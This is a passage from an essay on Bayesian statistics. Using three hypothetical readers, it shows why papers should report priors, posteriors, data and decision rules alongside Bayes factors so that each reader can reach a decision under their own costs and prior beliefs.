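| Prior odds of H1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Cost ratio k | 1 | 3.67 | 1/20 |
| Posterior odds | 6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| P(H1 \| D) | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| BF10 needed to act | 1 | 14.7 | 0.5 |
| Decision | Builds on the effect | Leaves it out | Starts the walks |

The teacher thinks the walks probably don't work but acts anyway, while the textbook author thinks they probably do but doesn't act. If the paper had used a Bayes factor threshold of 10 and reported "no discovery", it would have given the student and the teacher the wrong advice. A threshold of 3 would have been wrong for the textbook author.

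The second-to-last row also shows how much each person needed the study. The teacher should have started the walks even without it, since a BF10 of 1 was enough. The student was exactly undecided, so any evidence in favour would have been enough to decide her. The textbook author needs more data, and a second study would have to multiply his odds by a further 2.4, calculated with the within-model prior updated on the first study.

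Under Levi's rule, the teacher can't accept that there is an effect, because its probability is 0.38 and no permitted value of q allows accepting a hypothesis that is less likely than not. He doesn't need to accept it to decide whether to go for a walk.

The three also expect different gains. Multiplying the 5 points by each person's probability of H1 gives an expected gain of 4.3 points for the student, 3 for the textbook author and 1.9 for the teacher.

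The teacher's k of 1/20 assumes a gain of 5 points and a walk that takes lesson time worth 0.24 points. If the estimated gain were only 0.3 points, k would be 4 and he should not start the walks. He therefore needs the estimate as well as the Bayes factor, as Kadane and Dickey's theorem implies.

### What readers need in order to decide

Evidence-only reporting works only if the student, the textbook author and the teacher can do these calculations from the paper, and papers often don't contain enough information for that. John Kruschke's *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* cites a review of 70 epidemiological articles with Bayesian analyses, of which 33 didn't state the prior, 27 gave no credible intervals and 66 had no sensitivity analysis. In another review, of 99 applied Bayesian articles, 88% had no sensitivity analysis for the prior.

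Kruschke's checklist covers nearly everything a reader with different priors or costs would want. The table lists the parts that matter most for a decision. The last row extends his list. He asks authors to explain any loss function they use, but not to show what the decision would be under other people's loss functions.

| What the authors provide | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The data and a script that runs | Redo the analysis with other hypotheses or priors |
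| The likelihood and the within-model priors, with reasons | Judge whether H1 is the hypothesis that matters to them |
| The posterior distribution of the effect under H1 | Average a utility that depends on the size of the effect |
| BF10, with its values under other reasonable priors | Update their own prior odds and see how far the result could move |
| Posterior probabilities for a range of prior probabilities | Find their own belief without doing the arithmetic |
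| The best action for each combination of k and prior odds | Find their own decision |

The Bayes factor alone isn't enough to make a decision. Wong and colleagues note that one popular default test gives a factor of 4 in favour of no effect both for a study of 34 people with an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations and for a study of 738 people with an estimate of 0.07. The 95% interval for the effect runs from about −0.2 to 0.5 in the small study and from about 0 to 0.14 in the large one. Someone who would benefit only from an effect above 0.3 can give up after the large study but not after the small one.

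Morey and colleagues imagine two teams that test whether men and women differ in working memory, with 40 people of each sex and an observed difference of 0.2 standard deviations. One team's prior under H1 allows for small, moderate and large differences, while the other team expects any difference to be moderate. Their Bayes factors in favour of no difference are 3.0 and 4.0, respectively. Morey and colleagues don't consider either team mistaken, since the teams asked slightly different questions. But a reader with a third prior under H1 can't use either Bayes factor directly and needs the data.

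Some authors can't publish their data because of privacy or copyright. Kruschke suggests posting artificial data of the same form, which lets readers check that the script works but not check the results. He also suggests posting the draws from the posterior distribution when an analysis takes a long time to run. Readers can then average their own utilities over these draws.

The paper on walking could report the last row of the table in one sentence, by saying that a reader should act on H1 if k is below 6 times the reader's prior odds. If other reasonable priors give a BF10 between 2 and 8, the paper should also give the rule for those values. Across that range, the student and the teacher should still act, and the textbook author still shouldn't.

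Authors who make a decision themselves have more to report. Kruschke asks them to explain why a decision is meaningful, justify the posterior probability they require, and state the break-even prior, which is the lowest prior probability of the hypothesis at which the data would reach that posterior probability. With a BF10 of 6, the break-even prior is 0.38 under the textbook author's costs and 0.76 if the required posterior probability is 0.95. In the second case, only a reader who was already fairly confident in the effect should accept the claim.
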